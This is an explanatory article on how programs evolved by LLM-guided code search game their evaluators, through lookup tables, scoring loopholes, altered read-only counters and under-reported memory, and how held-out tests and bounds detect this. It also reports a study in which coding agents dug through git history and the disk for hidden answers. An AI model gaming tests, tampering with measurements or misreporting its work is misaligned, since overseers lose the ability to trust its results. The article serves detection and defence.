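# Hardcoded answers and lookup tables in LLM-guided code search: how evolved programs game their evaluator and how it is detected

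## How LLM-guided code search works, and when a stored answer is cheating

LLM-guided code search finds programs, or objects that programs can construct, by repeated variation and selection. A large language model (LLM) rewrites an existing program, and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that stays fixed, runs the new version on test cases and returns a score. The best-scoring programs are then rewritten in turn, for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and a scheduling rule that Google runs across its data centres. The system went on general sale in July 2026 (InfoQ, 2026).

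In LLM-guided code search, programs survive by scoring well, and nobody reads most of them. A program can score well by storing the answers to the test cases and looking them up. This is often cheating, but some respectable results in the field consist only of a stored list of numbers, so deciding when a stored answer is cheating takes care.

### The loop

AlphaEvolve's direct ancestor is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Both use the same basic loop, but FunSearch evolves a single Python function of ten or twenty lines and uses millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files in any language, needs only thousands of samples from stronger models, and puts far more context into each prompt.

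The user supplies an initial program that runs, even if it performs badly. Two comment lines, `EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`, mark the evolve block, the part of the file that the language model may change. The code around it connects it to the evaluator. The initial version can be almost empty, so a search may start from a useless hardcoded answer. Novikov and colleagues allow one-line functions that return a constant of the right type, and several FunSearch runs started from a function that returned 0.0 for every input.

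Each round then goes as follows (a simplified version of the code that Novikov and colleagues print):

```python
parent, others = database.sample()
prompt = write_prompt(parent, others)
edit = llm(prompt)
candidate = apply_edit(edit, parent)
score = evaluator(candidate)
database.add(candidate, score)
```

The database stores earlier programs with their scores. The system selects a parent from it, typically one of the better scorers, along with a few other programs as inspiration, and puts their code and scores in a prompt. In one example prompt, the parent is an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.862, shown below an earlier version that reached 0.796. The prompt can also include the user's advice, passages from the literature and the output of earlier runs. The language model replies with an edit, which gives a passage to find in the parent and its replacement. The edited parent is the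 candidate program.

Next the evaluator runs the candidate. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* describes a commercial service that proposes programs and receives scores, while the customer hosts and runs the code that computes the scores. For a mathematical problem, that code can be very short. It might call the candidate to build a graph, check that the graph has the required property, and return its size. Google Cloud's introductory tutorial asks for 26 circles in a unit square and scores a candidate by the sum of the radii. If two circles overlap, the evaluator returns minus infinity and a note on what went wrong, which is passed back to the language model. When testing takes a lot of time or computing power, the user can put a few easy cases first and run the hard ones only on candidates that pass.

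The scored candidate then enters the database and may become a parent itself. Always picking the top scorer would soon fill the database with near-copies of one idea, so AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, partly by keeping several populations ("islands") apart. FunSearch periodically wipes out its worst islands and restarts them from better ones. Much simpler set-ups also work. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script with no database, which keeps only the best program so far and makes one LLM call per round. The script broke ten records in Packomania, an online collection of best-known packings, for $28.

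Two open versions of the loop, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, appear often in the literature. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve. According to its README, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, it works with any LLM behind an OpenAI-compatible interface, whereas Google's service runs on Gemini models. ShinkaEvolve is built around the same cycle of proposing and scoring. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) used both to write rules that manage computer resources, and their design does not depend on which one runs the search.

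### Four terms, with code

A toy task helps here. Stack *n* identical blocks of length 1 at the edge of a table so that the top one sticks out as far as possible. The best overhang is half the *n*th harmonic number, ½(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), and a program that computes it needs two lines:

```python
def overhang(n):
    return sum(1 / k for k in range(1, n + 1)) / 2
```

A **hardcoded answer** is an output that stands in the program as a constant, with no computation from the input. This one is right for two blocks and wrong for any other number:

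```python
def overhang(n):
    return 0.75
```

A **lookup table** is a stored list that maps particular inputs to particular outputs:

```python
TABLE = {1: 0.5, 2: 0.75, 3: 0.9167}
def overhang(n):
    return TABLE.get(n, 0.0)
```

A **seen case** is a test case that has influenced the search, whether through the prompt, the feedback or the score:

```python
seen = [1, 2, 3]
score = sum(correct(program, n) for n in seen) / 3   # steers the search
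```

A **held-out case** is one that the user keeps back and runs only to check the result:

```python
held_out = [4, 10, 57]
check = sum(correct(program, n) for n in held_out) / 3   # after the search
```

If `correct` compares to four decimal places, the formula and the table both score 1 on the seen cases. On the held-out cases, the formula still scores 1 but the table scores 0. The code for the two kinds of case is practically identical, and they differ only in whether their results have influenced the search. If a user dislikes the result for *n* = 57 and restarts the search with new advice, 57 becomes a seen case.

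### One object, or a program for every size

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, using it in what they call search mode and generalizer mode. How to judge a stored answer depends mostly on which mode is used.

In search mode the user wants one good object of a fixed size, such as a packing of 11 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. The candidate programs are themselves search procedures. Each gets a time budget, say 100 seconds, and the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it can produce from there. This is economical because one slow, expensive LLM call starts a cheap computation that may try millions of constructions. The user needs only the object and can discard the program that found it. The hexagon run set a new record by fitting 11 unit hexagons inside a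 regular hexagon of side 3.931, and Johann Schellhorn later analysed and refined the packing.

A problem about sums and differences shows most clearly why a stored list is fine here. Take a finite set *U* of non-negative integers that contains 0. Write *U* + *U* for the set of all sums of two members and *U* − *U* for the set of all differences. A known inequality turns any such set (with one side condition on its size) into a lower bound on a constant that interests number theorists:

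1 + log(|*U* − *U*| / |*U* + *U*|) / log(2 max *U* + 1)

For *U* = {0, 1, 3} there are seven differences and six sums, and the bound is about 1.079. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.14465. AlphaEvolve's search found a set of 2,003 integers that gives 1.1479, and later one of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584. There would be nothing wrong with a candidate program that only printed those 54,265 integers, because anyone can count the sums and differences and calculate the bound, regardless of how the list was found. The list's bound is still valid, although other mathematicians have since pushed the record past 1.173 by different methods.

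A stored answer is legitimate if it passes an exact check, but such a check is not always available. It is easy when the answer consists of integers. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues had the evaluator round every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, so any success was an exact identity with no numerical error. Exact checks are harder for points on a sphere. Georgiev and colleagues searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points on which every polynomial up to some degree has the same average as it does over the whole sphere. They accepted any configuration with an error below 10⁻⁸, describe the results as high-precision candidates, and leave to future work a computer-assisted proof that a true design lies nearby. Without that proof, a stored list of coordinates is a legitimate candidate but not yet an established design.

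Generalizer mode requires a program that solves the problem for any given *n*. The evaluator runs each candidate on a range of sizes and combines the results, in the hope that the language model will infer a general pattern from good solutions for small *n*. In one trial, Georgiev and colleagues used a disguised version of the block-stacking problem. They asked only for a function that takes *n* and returns a list of positions that scores highly under some unexplained scoring code. After one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve had a correct recursive rule. In the next round, it rewrote the rule in terms of harmonic numbers, placing block *k* (counting from zero) at ½(*H*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋ₖ₋₁), less a tiny tolerance, where *H*ₙ is the *n*th harmonic number. The program is correct even for stack sizes it was not scored on.

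If it were replaced by a table of the correct positions for every *n* that the evaluator tries, the score would be the same. The table would be worthless as an answer to the question, because the claim is about all *n* and the table omits nearly all of them. The same list that was a result in search mode is a shortcut here, meaning a way of scoring well without doing the task the evaluator is meant to measure.

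A stored answer is therefore cheating if the program doesn't do what its users claim on inputs outside the scored set. In search mode, the claim is about a single object, so there are no such inputs and the only question is whether the object is valid. In generalizer mode, almost every input is outside the scored set. Whether a program cheats thus depends on what its users claim for it as well as on its code.

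The same search loop can run on problems where a stored answer is acceptable and on problems where it is cheating. Google Cloud's tutorial has an example of each. The first is packing 26 circles, where a stored list of centres and radii would be a perfectly good result. The second is evolving a heuristic for the travelling salesman problem (find a short round trip through 50 cities), scored by the average length of its tours on five fixed maps. A candidate that recognised each map and returned a stored tour would score very well but be useless on a sixth map. The evolve block keeps the evaluator frozen, so a candidate can't change how it is scored, but it can still store the five tours. The tutorial is therefore too generous when it credits the block with letting the search improve a program "without gaming the metric".

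### The cases in between

Many legitimate programs contain constants and tables, so banning them outright would exclude good programs. FunSearch's own fixed code has several, written by people. One lists seven symbols, each standing for a triple of digits, and another is a lookup table that gives the number of non-zero digits in each triple (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). The lookup table covers all seven symbols, so there is no input on which it could fail. A table that covers its whole domain is one way of writing a function. So is a constant precomputed to save time, provided it holds for every input the program will meet.

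FunSearch's best heuristic for one family of bin-packing benchmarks looks more suspicious. Items arrive one at a time, and the program ranks the bins for each. The evolved function sets a bin's priority by the space that would remain in it: 4 for 2 units or less, 3 for up to 3, 2 for up to 5, and so on down to 0.99. These numbers surely owe something to the cases used in the search. But the function's conditions depend on leftover space, which any packing problem has, and nothing in them identifies a particular test case. The function is therefore a tuned rule, possibly an overtuned one, and only testing it on other cases can show which. For a second family of benchmarks, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched on problems with 5,000 items and tested on problems with 10,000, and they excluded any function that explicitly used the number of bins. Over ten runs, the evolved heuristics averaged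 0.44% excess bins, against 3.90% for the better of two standard rules.

Programs that mix stored answers with computation most often store a table of small base cases. The Tammes problem asks for *N* points on a sphere with the closest pair as far apart as possible. Mathematicians have solved it for *N* from 3 to 14 and for 24. Georgiev and colleagues found that the programs AlphaEvolve evolved for it often began by checking for particular small values of *N* and used an optimisation procedure for the rest. They were working in search mode, so this did no harm. If such a program were offered as a general solver, a reader would need to discount the separate branches for small *N*, because success at *N* = 12 would be no evidence of how well the optimisation procedure handles *N* = 200.

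A reader would have to discount the separate branches. The scores weakly support this. AlphaEvolve's results match the best known values to every printed digit at *N* = 3, 7 and 12, but fall slightly short at *N* = 200, with 0.2608 against 0.2610.

Some researchers specialise heuristics on purpose. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 cache-eviction algorithms (rules for what to delete when a fast memory is full) on 106 recorded workloads, and no algorithm came first on even half of them. They conclude that a separate rule should be evolved for each workload. Such a rule may do badly on other workloads without contradicting the claim made for it, which covers only its own. But that claim includes the workload's future traffic, where a rule that had stored which items recur in the recording would fail.

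A program meant for a narrow range of inputs can be tested on held-out cases from that range, and Google's scheduling rule is a good example. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. They evolved it on historical snapshots, then tested it on more recent data that the search had not used. They put it into service after that test, and it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. For a rule that chooses how to divide large matrix multiplications, they collected the input shapes that real users needed, gave half to the search and held out the other half.

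### Shortcuts that store nothing

Memorising cases is only one way for a program to get a score it has not earned. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) lists hardcoded outputs alongside two other risks, exploiting edge cases in the scoring function and modifying the evaluation code, and each has a different remedy. Georgiev and colleagues met a scoring flaw when they asked for 100 points along a curve from graph theory and tried to minimise the area under straight lines joining them. The true curve bulges upwards between its corners, so AlphaEvolve's programs spaced the points to let the lines cut beneath it, which made the area smaller than the mathematical optimum. These programs stored no answers. Programs can also break a rule that the evaluator fails to check, as evolved cache policies did in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided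 Program Evolution* (2026), or misreport their resource use, as when some of Dwivedula and colleagues' programs declared less memory than they used. They can also tamper with the measurement. In the same study, four of ten heuristics written by a coding agent altered internal counters that were supposed to be read-only. Held-out cases expose a lookup table, because it has no answer stored for a new input, but they don't expose a program that under-reports its memory, because it does so on new inputs too and still scores well.

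## Why passing a finite set of cases does not show that a program is general

In Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants must find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. For an *n* × *n* grid, the answer is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up, which is 2,112 for *n* = 2025.

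Suppose a user of code search wants a program that gives this number for every *n*, and the evaluator scores candidates on *n* = 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. Three candidates come in:

```python
from math import ceil, floor, sqrt

def table(n):
    return {4: 5, 9: 12, 16: 21, 25: 32, 36: 45}.get(n, 0)

def rounded_down(n):
    return n + 2 * floor(sqrt(n)) - 3

def rounded_up(n):
    return ceil(n + 2 * sqrt(n) - 3)
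```

All three programs score 5 out of 5. The first is a lookup table and returns 0 for any other grid. The second is correct when *n* is a square number, because √*n* is whole and rounding changes nothing, but it is wrong for every other *n*. If *n* lies strictly between *k*² and (*k* + 1)², then 2√*n* is more than 2*k*, so the true answer contains at least 2*k* + 1 where the second program has 2*k*. The program's answer is one tile too low for *n* up to *k*² + *k*, and two tiles too low from there to the next square.

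| *n* | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `table` | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| `rounded_down` | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 2112 |
| `rounded_up` (correct) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 2112 |

Only 45 of the numbers from 1 to 2025 are squares, so the second program is wrong on the other 1,980. Held-out cases might not reveal this. If a user held out 49, 64 and 81, the table would fail but the second program would still pass.

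Such patterns also mislead people and models outside code search. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) is a case study of GPT-5 working on this problem with human prompts. GPT-5 computed some small grids and guessed 2(*n* − 1), which is right for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 but gives 6 at *n* = 4, where the answer is 5. After a hint to look at squares, because 2025 = 45², it used the cases *n* = 4, 9, 16 and 25 to conjecture *k*² + 2*k* − 3 for *n* = *k*², which is the second program's formula. This was enough for the competition, which asks about only one grid.

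Georgiev and colleagues ran much the same experiment with AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode. Their candidates had to return an actual tiling for each *n*, so no program could score well by reporting too low a number. A tiling with overlaps got an infinite penalty, and one that left the wrong number of gaps in a row or column got a finite one. Otherwise, fewer tiles meant a better score. The prompt asked for a construction that works for all *n*, but the evaluator ran the candidates only on perfect squares, small and large. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all of them. Some of its programs generated the right tiling directly, while others used methods that worked but had no visible principle behind them. They then ran one program on every *n*. It was optimal on the squares and on some other sizes, but used too many tiles elsewhere.

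Nothing in their account points to stored answers. The construction that is optimal for squares is not quite the one that is optimal in general, and the score never rewarded the difference. The request for "all *n*" was in the prompt, where it had no effect on which programs survived. They leave for later an experiment to measure how long the search would take with every *n* in the score.

### How many cases would be enough

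More cases do help, and a short calculation shows how much, provided that somebody fixes the programs before drawing the cases. Let a program's error rate be the share of inputs on which it is wrong, for inputs drawn at random from some agreed range. A program with an error rate above ε gets one random case right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets *m* independent cases all right with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*. With *N* programs, the chance that at least one bad program slips through is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

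P(some program with error rate above ε passes all *m* cases) ≤ *N*(1 − ε)^*m*

Statisticians call this step a union bound. Suppose a user has 10,000 candidates, tolerates an error rate of 5%, and accepts a 1% risk that any worse program passes every case. Then 10,000 × 0.95^*m* must be at most 0.01, so 0.95^*m* must be at most one in a million. The user therefore needs *m* ≥ ln(1,000,000) / −ln(0.95) ≈ 269.3, or 270 cases.

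A single finished program needs far fewer cases. For 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%, 0.95^*m* must fall to 0.05, which takes 59 cases. Checking ten finalists together at the same level takes 104. Each tenfold increase in the number of programs adds only about 45 cases, but a stricter error rate can add many more. Certifying one program at 1% instead of 5% takes 299 cases.

Passing five cases, as in the tiling example, is very weak evidence that a program is general. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes five random cases 77% of the time. Even a program that is wrong on half of inputs passes all five 1 time in 32, so about 300 of 10,000 such programs would get a perfect score.

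Many evaluators return an average score rather than pass or fail, and estimating an average accurately takes more cases. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the corresponding bound, again for programs fixed in advance. The chance that any of *N* averages measured on *m* cases is off by more than ε is at most 2*N*·exp(−2ε²*m*). With 10,000 programs, a margin of five percentage points and a 1% risk, this comes to 2,902 cases, more than ten times as many as before.

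All these figures assume that the cases come from the inputs the claim covers. For the second tiling program, the choice of cases matters much more than their number. It would pass all 270 cases if they were perfect squares, but it would pass two values of *n* drawn at random from 1 to 2025 with a probability of only 1 in 2,025, because both must be squares and each is a square with probability 1/45.

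A low error rate does not make a program correct either. Nobody can draw uniformly from all whole numbers, so the user has to pick a range. A program that fails just above that range will pass every time, and so will a table that covers the whole range. Only a proof can show that a program is correct for every *n*.

Georgiev and colleagues worked this way on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. They scored each construction on many large primes. When one did well, they asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula for its size and a proof, then compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. Agreement gave them "some confidence". To be certain, in one case they used another system, AlphaProof, to turn the argument into a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions there was no exact formula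 to compare with and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked the proof by hand.

Using many cases can also be expensive. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues had programs guess hidden mathematical functions with help from a language model. They used about a hundred functions per evaluation so that a program specialized in one type of function could not score well by luck. Each evaluation then took hundreds of LLM calls, so they could afford only very cheap models.

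### Programs bred on the cases that score them

The bound of 270 cases does not apply to 10,000 candidates from a real search, because it assumes that each program is fixed before anyone draws the cases. In code search, even the second candidate depends on how the first one scored. In the extreme case, the language model sees the cases and writes a table of their answers. The table passes with probability 1 whatever its error rate, so (1 − ε)^*m* does not give its probability of passing. Feedback from scores is enough to invalidate the bound, even if the model never sees the cases.

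In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used pure noise to show that a classifier can score well on held-out data without generalizing. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label picked by coin flip, and split them into a training set and a holdout set. No classifier can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data of this kind. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not tiny in either, then let the 500 strongest attributes vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, because using the holdout to check each attribute had fitted the classifier to the holdout as well.

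Blum and Hardt describe an even simpler attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where participants submit lists of predicted labels and see only a score. The attacker submits *k* random lists, throws away those that score worse than chance, and takes a majority vote of the rest. With *m* hidden labels, the final list beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*m*), even though the attacker has learned nothing about the task. In their test, the leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but remained at chance on the other 8,000.

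The union bound can be repaired, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. Suppose everything the search learned from the cases fits into *k* bits. Then there are at most 2^*k* possible histories, and once the language model's random choices are fixed, each history leads to one final program. In principle, somebody could list those 2^*k* programs before drawing the cases. Dwork and colleagues show that the old guarantee then holds with the risk multiplied by 2^*k*, so for the all-correct test the bound becomes 2^*k*(1 − ε)^*m*.

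At ε = 5%, each bit of feedback requires about 13.5 more cases. A hundred rounds in which the search learns only "passed" or "failed" would need 1,442 cases to keep the risk at 1%. A score printed to five decimals can carry nearly 17 bits each time, and an evaluator that returns a failed input with its expected answer reveals even more. After thousands of rounds, the guarantee no longer holds for any number of cases that people actually use. A perfect score then puts no limit on how often a program can fail, though the program may still be good.

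Both groups designed ways to reveal less about the test data. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. An error rate can fall by that margin only so many times before it reaches zero, so a short list of improvements describes the whole history of published scores. As a result, the worst error on the leaderboard grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's can grow with the square root. The Ladder also withstood a version of the voting attack that Blum and Hardt had strengthened to use against it.

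Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score and reveals nothing else. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and counts that answer against the user's limit. It prevented the false 63% on the coin-flip data, though with weaker settings than the proof requires. When the researchers planted 20 attributes that carried a little information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

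Reusing a test set sometimes does little harm. Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-quality competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder's ranking hardly differed from the original. The ordinary leaderboard's errors had mostly stayed within normal statistical variation. Blum and Hardt suggest that people are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best.

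Code search does not limit feedback this way. The database typically stores every candidate's score, selection acts on tiny differences, and the prompt shows the scores of earlier programs. Running several populations on the same cases may make the problem worse. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of samples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, and separate islands or repeated runs resemble separate accounts. No rule about publishing scores helps if the prompt contains the cases themselves.

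The remedy is to stop the search, freeze one program and test it on fresh cases. This reduces *N* to 1 and the number of cases required to 59. If the program fails and the search resumes, the next check needs 59 new cases.

### Tables grow and algorithms do not

A program's length gives some evidence of whether it is general, regardless of how the search found it. A lookup table needs an entry for every case, so it gets longer as the evaluator adds cases. The tiling formula, `ceil(n+2*sqrt(n)-3)`, is 19 characters long however many cases there are. The table for two cases, `{4:5,9:12}[n]`, is 13 characters long, but the table for three is 19, for five is 31, and for a thousand would be roughly 10,000. A short program that passes a thousand varied cases therefore cannot be storing a thousand unrelated answers.

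There are fewer than 2^(*L*+1) programs of at most *L* bits. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them has an error rate above ε and still passes all *m* cases is at most 2^(*L*+1)(1 − ε)^*m*. This holds no matter how many rounds of feedback led to a particular program, because the set of possible programs is fixed before any cases are drawn or the search starts.

At seven bits a character, the tiling formula is 133 bits long. By this bound, passing about 1,900 random cases would show that its error rate is at most 5%, with a 1% risk of being wrong, even if the search had used the same cases to select programs. Each further case allows the program to be only 0.074 bits longer. A lookup table that adds an entry for each case grows by dozens of bits each time, so it never meets the bound.

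Georgiev and colleagues hope for a similar effect from searching among programs rather than directly among mathematical objects. Many elegant objects have short programs, but the far more numerous mediocre ones may not, so the search may favour structured objects. They also report that programs generalised better when the prompt showed earlier solutions only for small *n*. They attribute this to scarce data pushing the model towards more basic ideas. Scarce data would also leave the model with fewer answers to copy.

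The argument is weak in several common situations. With two or three cases, the table is no longer than the formula, as the character counts show. Short answers also weaken the argument. If the task is a yes-or-no question about the inputs 0 to 9, the eight-character program `871>>n&1` gets all ten answers from the binary digits of 871, and few general algorithms are that short. If nearly all the answers are "no", a program that always returns "no" is shorter still and will usually pass.

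Long algorithms cause the opposite problem. AlphaEvolve's programs can run to hundreds of lines. For a program of 200 lines of 40 characters each, the bound would require about 750,000 cases, and adding a table of fifty answers would hardly change the program's length. Length is therefore weak evidence of whether a program of that size is general or relies on hardcoded answers.

Short programs can also be wrong without storing any answers. Without its rounding, the tiling formula becomes `n+2*sqrt(n)-3`, which is shorter than the correct program and passes all five squares, but gives 6.47 tiles at *n* = 5. A preference for short programs would choose it over the correct one. Such a preference helps reject lookup tables, but rejecting a simple rule that happens to fit requires test cases on which the rule fails.

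### The precedent in program repair

Software engineers ran into this problem in automated program repair, years before language models wrote the candidate programs. A repair system takes a program that fails some of the tests in its test suite and searches for a patch, an edit that makes every test pass. GenProg, an early and much-studied system, used genetic programming. It made random edits, scored each edited program by the tests it passed, and recombined the better ones. Today's LLM-guided code search uses the same loop, except that a language model writes the edits.

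GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that GenProg's patches were correct for 2 of those defects. Of two related systems, RSRepair produced correct patches for 2 of 24 defects and AE for 3 of 105.

The drop from 55 to 2 has two causes. For 37 of the defects, none of the patched programs gave correct outputs even on the test suite. Some acceptance tests checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and an evaluator that also checked the output would have caught the fault on the same inputs. The evidence about finite sets of cases comes only from 16 of the other 18 defects, for which GenProg's patches gave correct outputs on the suite but were still wrong.

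The wrong patches were not lookup tables either. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed properly, 104 amounted to deleting something, such as a block of code that the tests barely exercised. Some deletions removed features that users wanted, and some opened security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, which was at least as good as any of the three systems it imitated. Deletions are among the shortest possible edits, so preferring simple patches would have made the problem worse.

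Extra test cases can only reject programs, so the search must still be able to reach a correct one. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the defects it had failed to fix, adding tests that exposed each wrong patch, it produced no patches at all. One likely reason is that its available edits included a correct repair for very few of the defects.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting under controlled conditions, using 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification, with six to nine tests per program, and a tool generated most of the other from a reference solution. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later called RSRepair) searched for patches using the instructor's tests, and the study evaluated those patches on the second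 suite. Every patch passed all the instructor's tests. The median patch from each system passed 75% of the tests in the second suite, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

As with the perfect squares, the choice of tests mattered, and suites that covered more of the program's behaviour led to better patches. When Smith and colleagues swapped the suites and searched with the generated tests, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests. Trimming patches to their essential edits did not reduce overfitting. For programs that already passed most of their tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out behaviour than to repair it. The students also overfitted, although the grading system had told them only how many tests they passed. Neither tool did significantly better than the students. The programs were about 20 lines long, so the percentages may not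 apply to larger software.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Long and Rinard of two later repair systems. Across the defects studied, incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Enlarging the set of possible edits could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the search stopped when it found a wrong patch first. Wu and colleagues point out that the ratios are specific to those systems. But a weak evaluator also has many chances to accept a wrong program when a language model proposes many candidates.

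*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) attributes the problem to undecidability and argues that overfitting is inherent in repair without a full specification. The conclusion seems right, but the tiling programs support it without relying on undecidability. Two programs can agree on any finite list of inputs and differ on the next one, even when it is easy to decide which is correct. Undecidability is more relevant to proving programs correct, the alternative to testing, because no general procedure can determine for every program whether it meets its specification.

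Language models have made program repair far more capable, but their patches can still pass the available tests and fail others. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied 449 real issues in Python projects, using two models that are now well out of date. The system generated a test from each issue report, and hidden tests from the project's developers checked the patch. Among patches that passed the generated test, 21.8% failed the hidden or existing tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with GPT-4o. Letting the models revise failed patches against the generated test raised these rates to 25.5% and 35.9%. In one example, the generated test checked how a web page displays simple structured data. The revised patch handled that input but returned a blank for data that the format can't represent, which the hidden test required it to display.

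Ahmed and colleagues also tried giving the model up to 15 attempts without showing it the generated test, telling it only whether each patch had passed. Claude produced 14 more patches that passed the generated test this way, but 8 of them failed the hidden tests. The numbers are small, and some of the failures may be due to errors in the generated tests.

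## How the answers get into the program

A language model may read the correct answers in the prompt or in files, extract them from the evaluator's feedback, or recall them from its training data. Answers can also get into the program even if the model never had access to them. A program can save its own outputs while the evaluator is running it, and a search can adjust constants until they fit the seen cases.

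| Source of the answers | What the program stores | How it shows in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases in the prompt or workspace | Expected outputs for particular inputs | Branches or table entries that name those inputs |
| Evaluator feedback | Values learned from scores or error messages | Unexplained constants, sometimes after versions that failed on purpose |
| Training data | A published construction or formula | A finished answer in an early version, with no search behind it |
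| A cache filled at run time | Its own earlier outputs | A container that keeps its contents between calls |
| Tuning | Thresholds, weights or coefficients | Precise numbers inside an ordinary-looking rule |

### Test cases in the prompt or workspace

Suppose the prompt for the tiling problem mentions that a 25 × 25 grid needs 32 tiles. The easiest way to raise the score is to add a branch for that one input:

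```python
def tiles(n):
    if n == 25:
        return 32
    return 2 * n - 2
```

The last line counts the tiles in a simple but wasteful construction that works on every grid. For *n* = 25, the case the evaluator tests, this general rule would give 48, and the branch hides that weakness.

Many legitimate programs also branch on their input. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. One kernel had to score the tokens in a sequence and return the 2,048 with the highest scores. If a sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, all of them belong in the answer, so the kernel skips the scoring. This branch fully handles 69 of the 128 test workloads and is correct for every sequence that short, including untested ones. The tiling branch is different because nothing in the problem makes 25 special.

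Few published examples seem to show evolved programs with a branch or table of expected outputs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* names such programs as a risk, but the exploits that researchers describe in detail mostly break a rule that the evaluator did not check. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, an evolved policy chose which tokens to keep in a limited memory, and the evaluator accepted its list without checking the length against the limit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program meant to balance work among the "experts", or sub-networks, of a large model. The program achieved good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve runs, partly because some evaluators tested a condition such as positivity only at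 selected points when it had to hold everywhere.

Published reports of lookup tables may be scarce because many prompts include scores but no expected outputs, or because a stored list is often what the user wants in search mode. Researchers may also discard such programs without writing about them, or never notice them, since nobody reads most candidates. So the small number of published cases is only weak evidence that tables are rare.

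There is better evidence that models look for answers when they can. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents 20 repair tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The agents ran on eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and each model tried every task three times. A repair counted as successful if it passed hidden tests. Gui blocked the network, made the files read-only and removed all later versions from the project history, so there was no answer to find.

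Nearly every model looked for one anyway. The agents typically tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. They began by looking through the project's history for a later change that fixed the bug. Some then searched Git's internal storage for deleted material, or the whole disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. More models tended to search on harder tasks. The only two tasks on which no model searched were correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list. The baseline made no such searches apart from some queries about installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

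Some of the other behaviour that Gui flags, such as listing the system's header files, could also be innocent, so the study may overstate how often models were looking for the answer. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where they could find the answer. This is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models and could not test it.

These were repair agents with a command line, and they did not use evolutionary search. In the basic code-search loop, the model receives only its prompt and returns an edit, so it can't explore a disk. But newer systems give the model tools, and the candidate programs run on the evaluator's machine even when the model has no tools.

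### Evaluator feedback

Error messages can reveal much more about the test cases than scores do. If a candidate crashes and the evaluator passes the message back to the model, the message can contain anything the candidate computed before it crashed.

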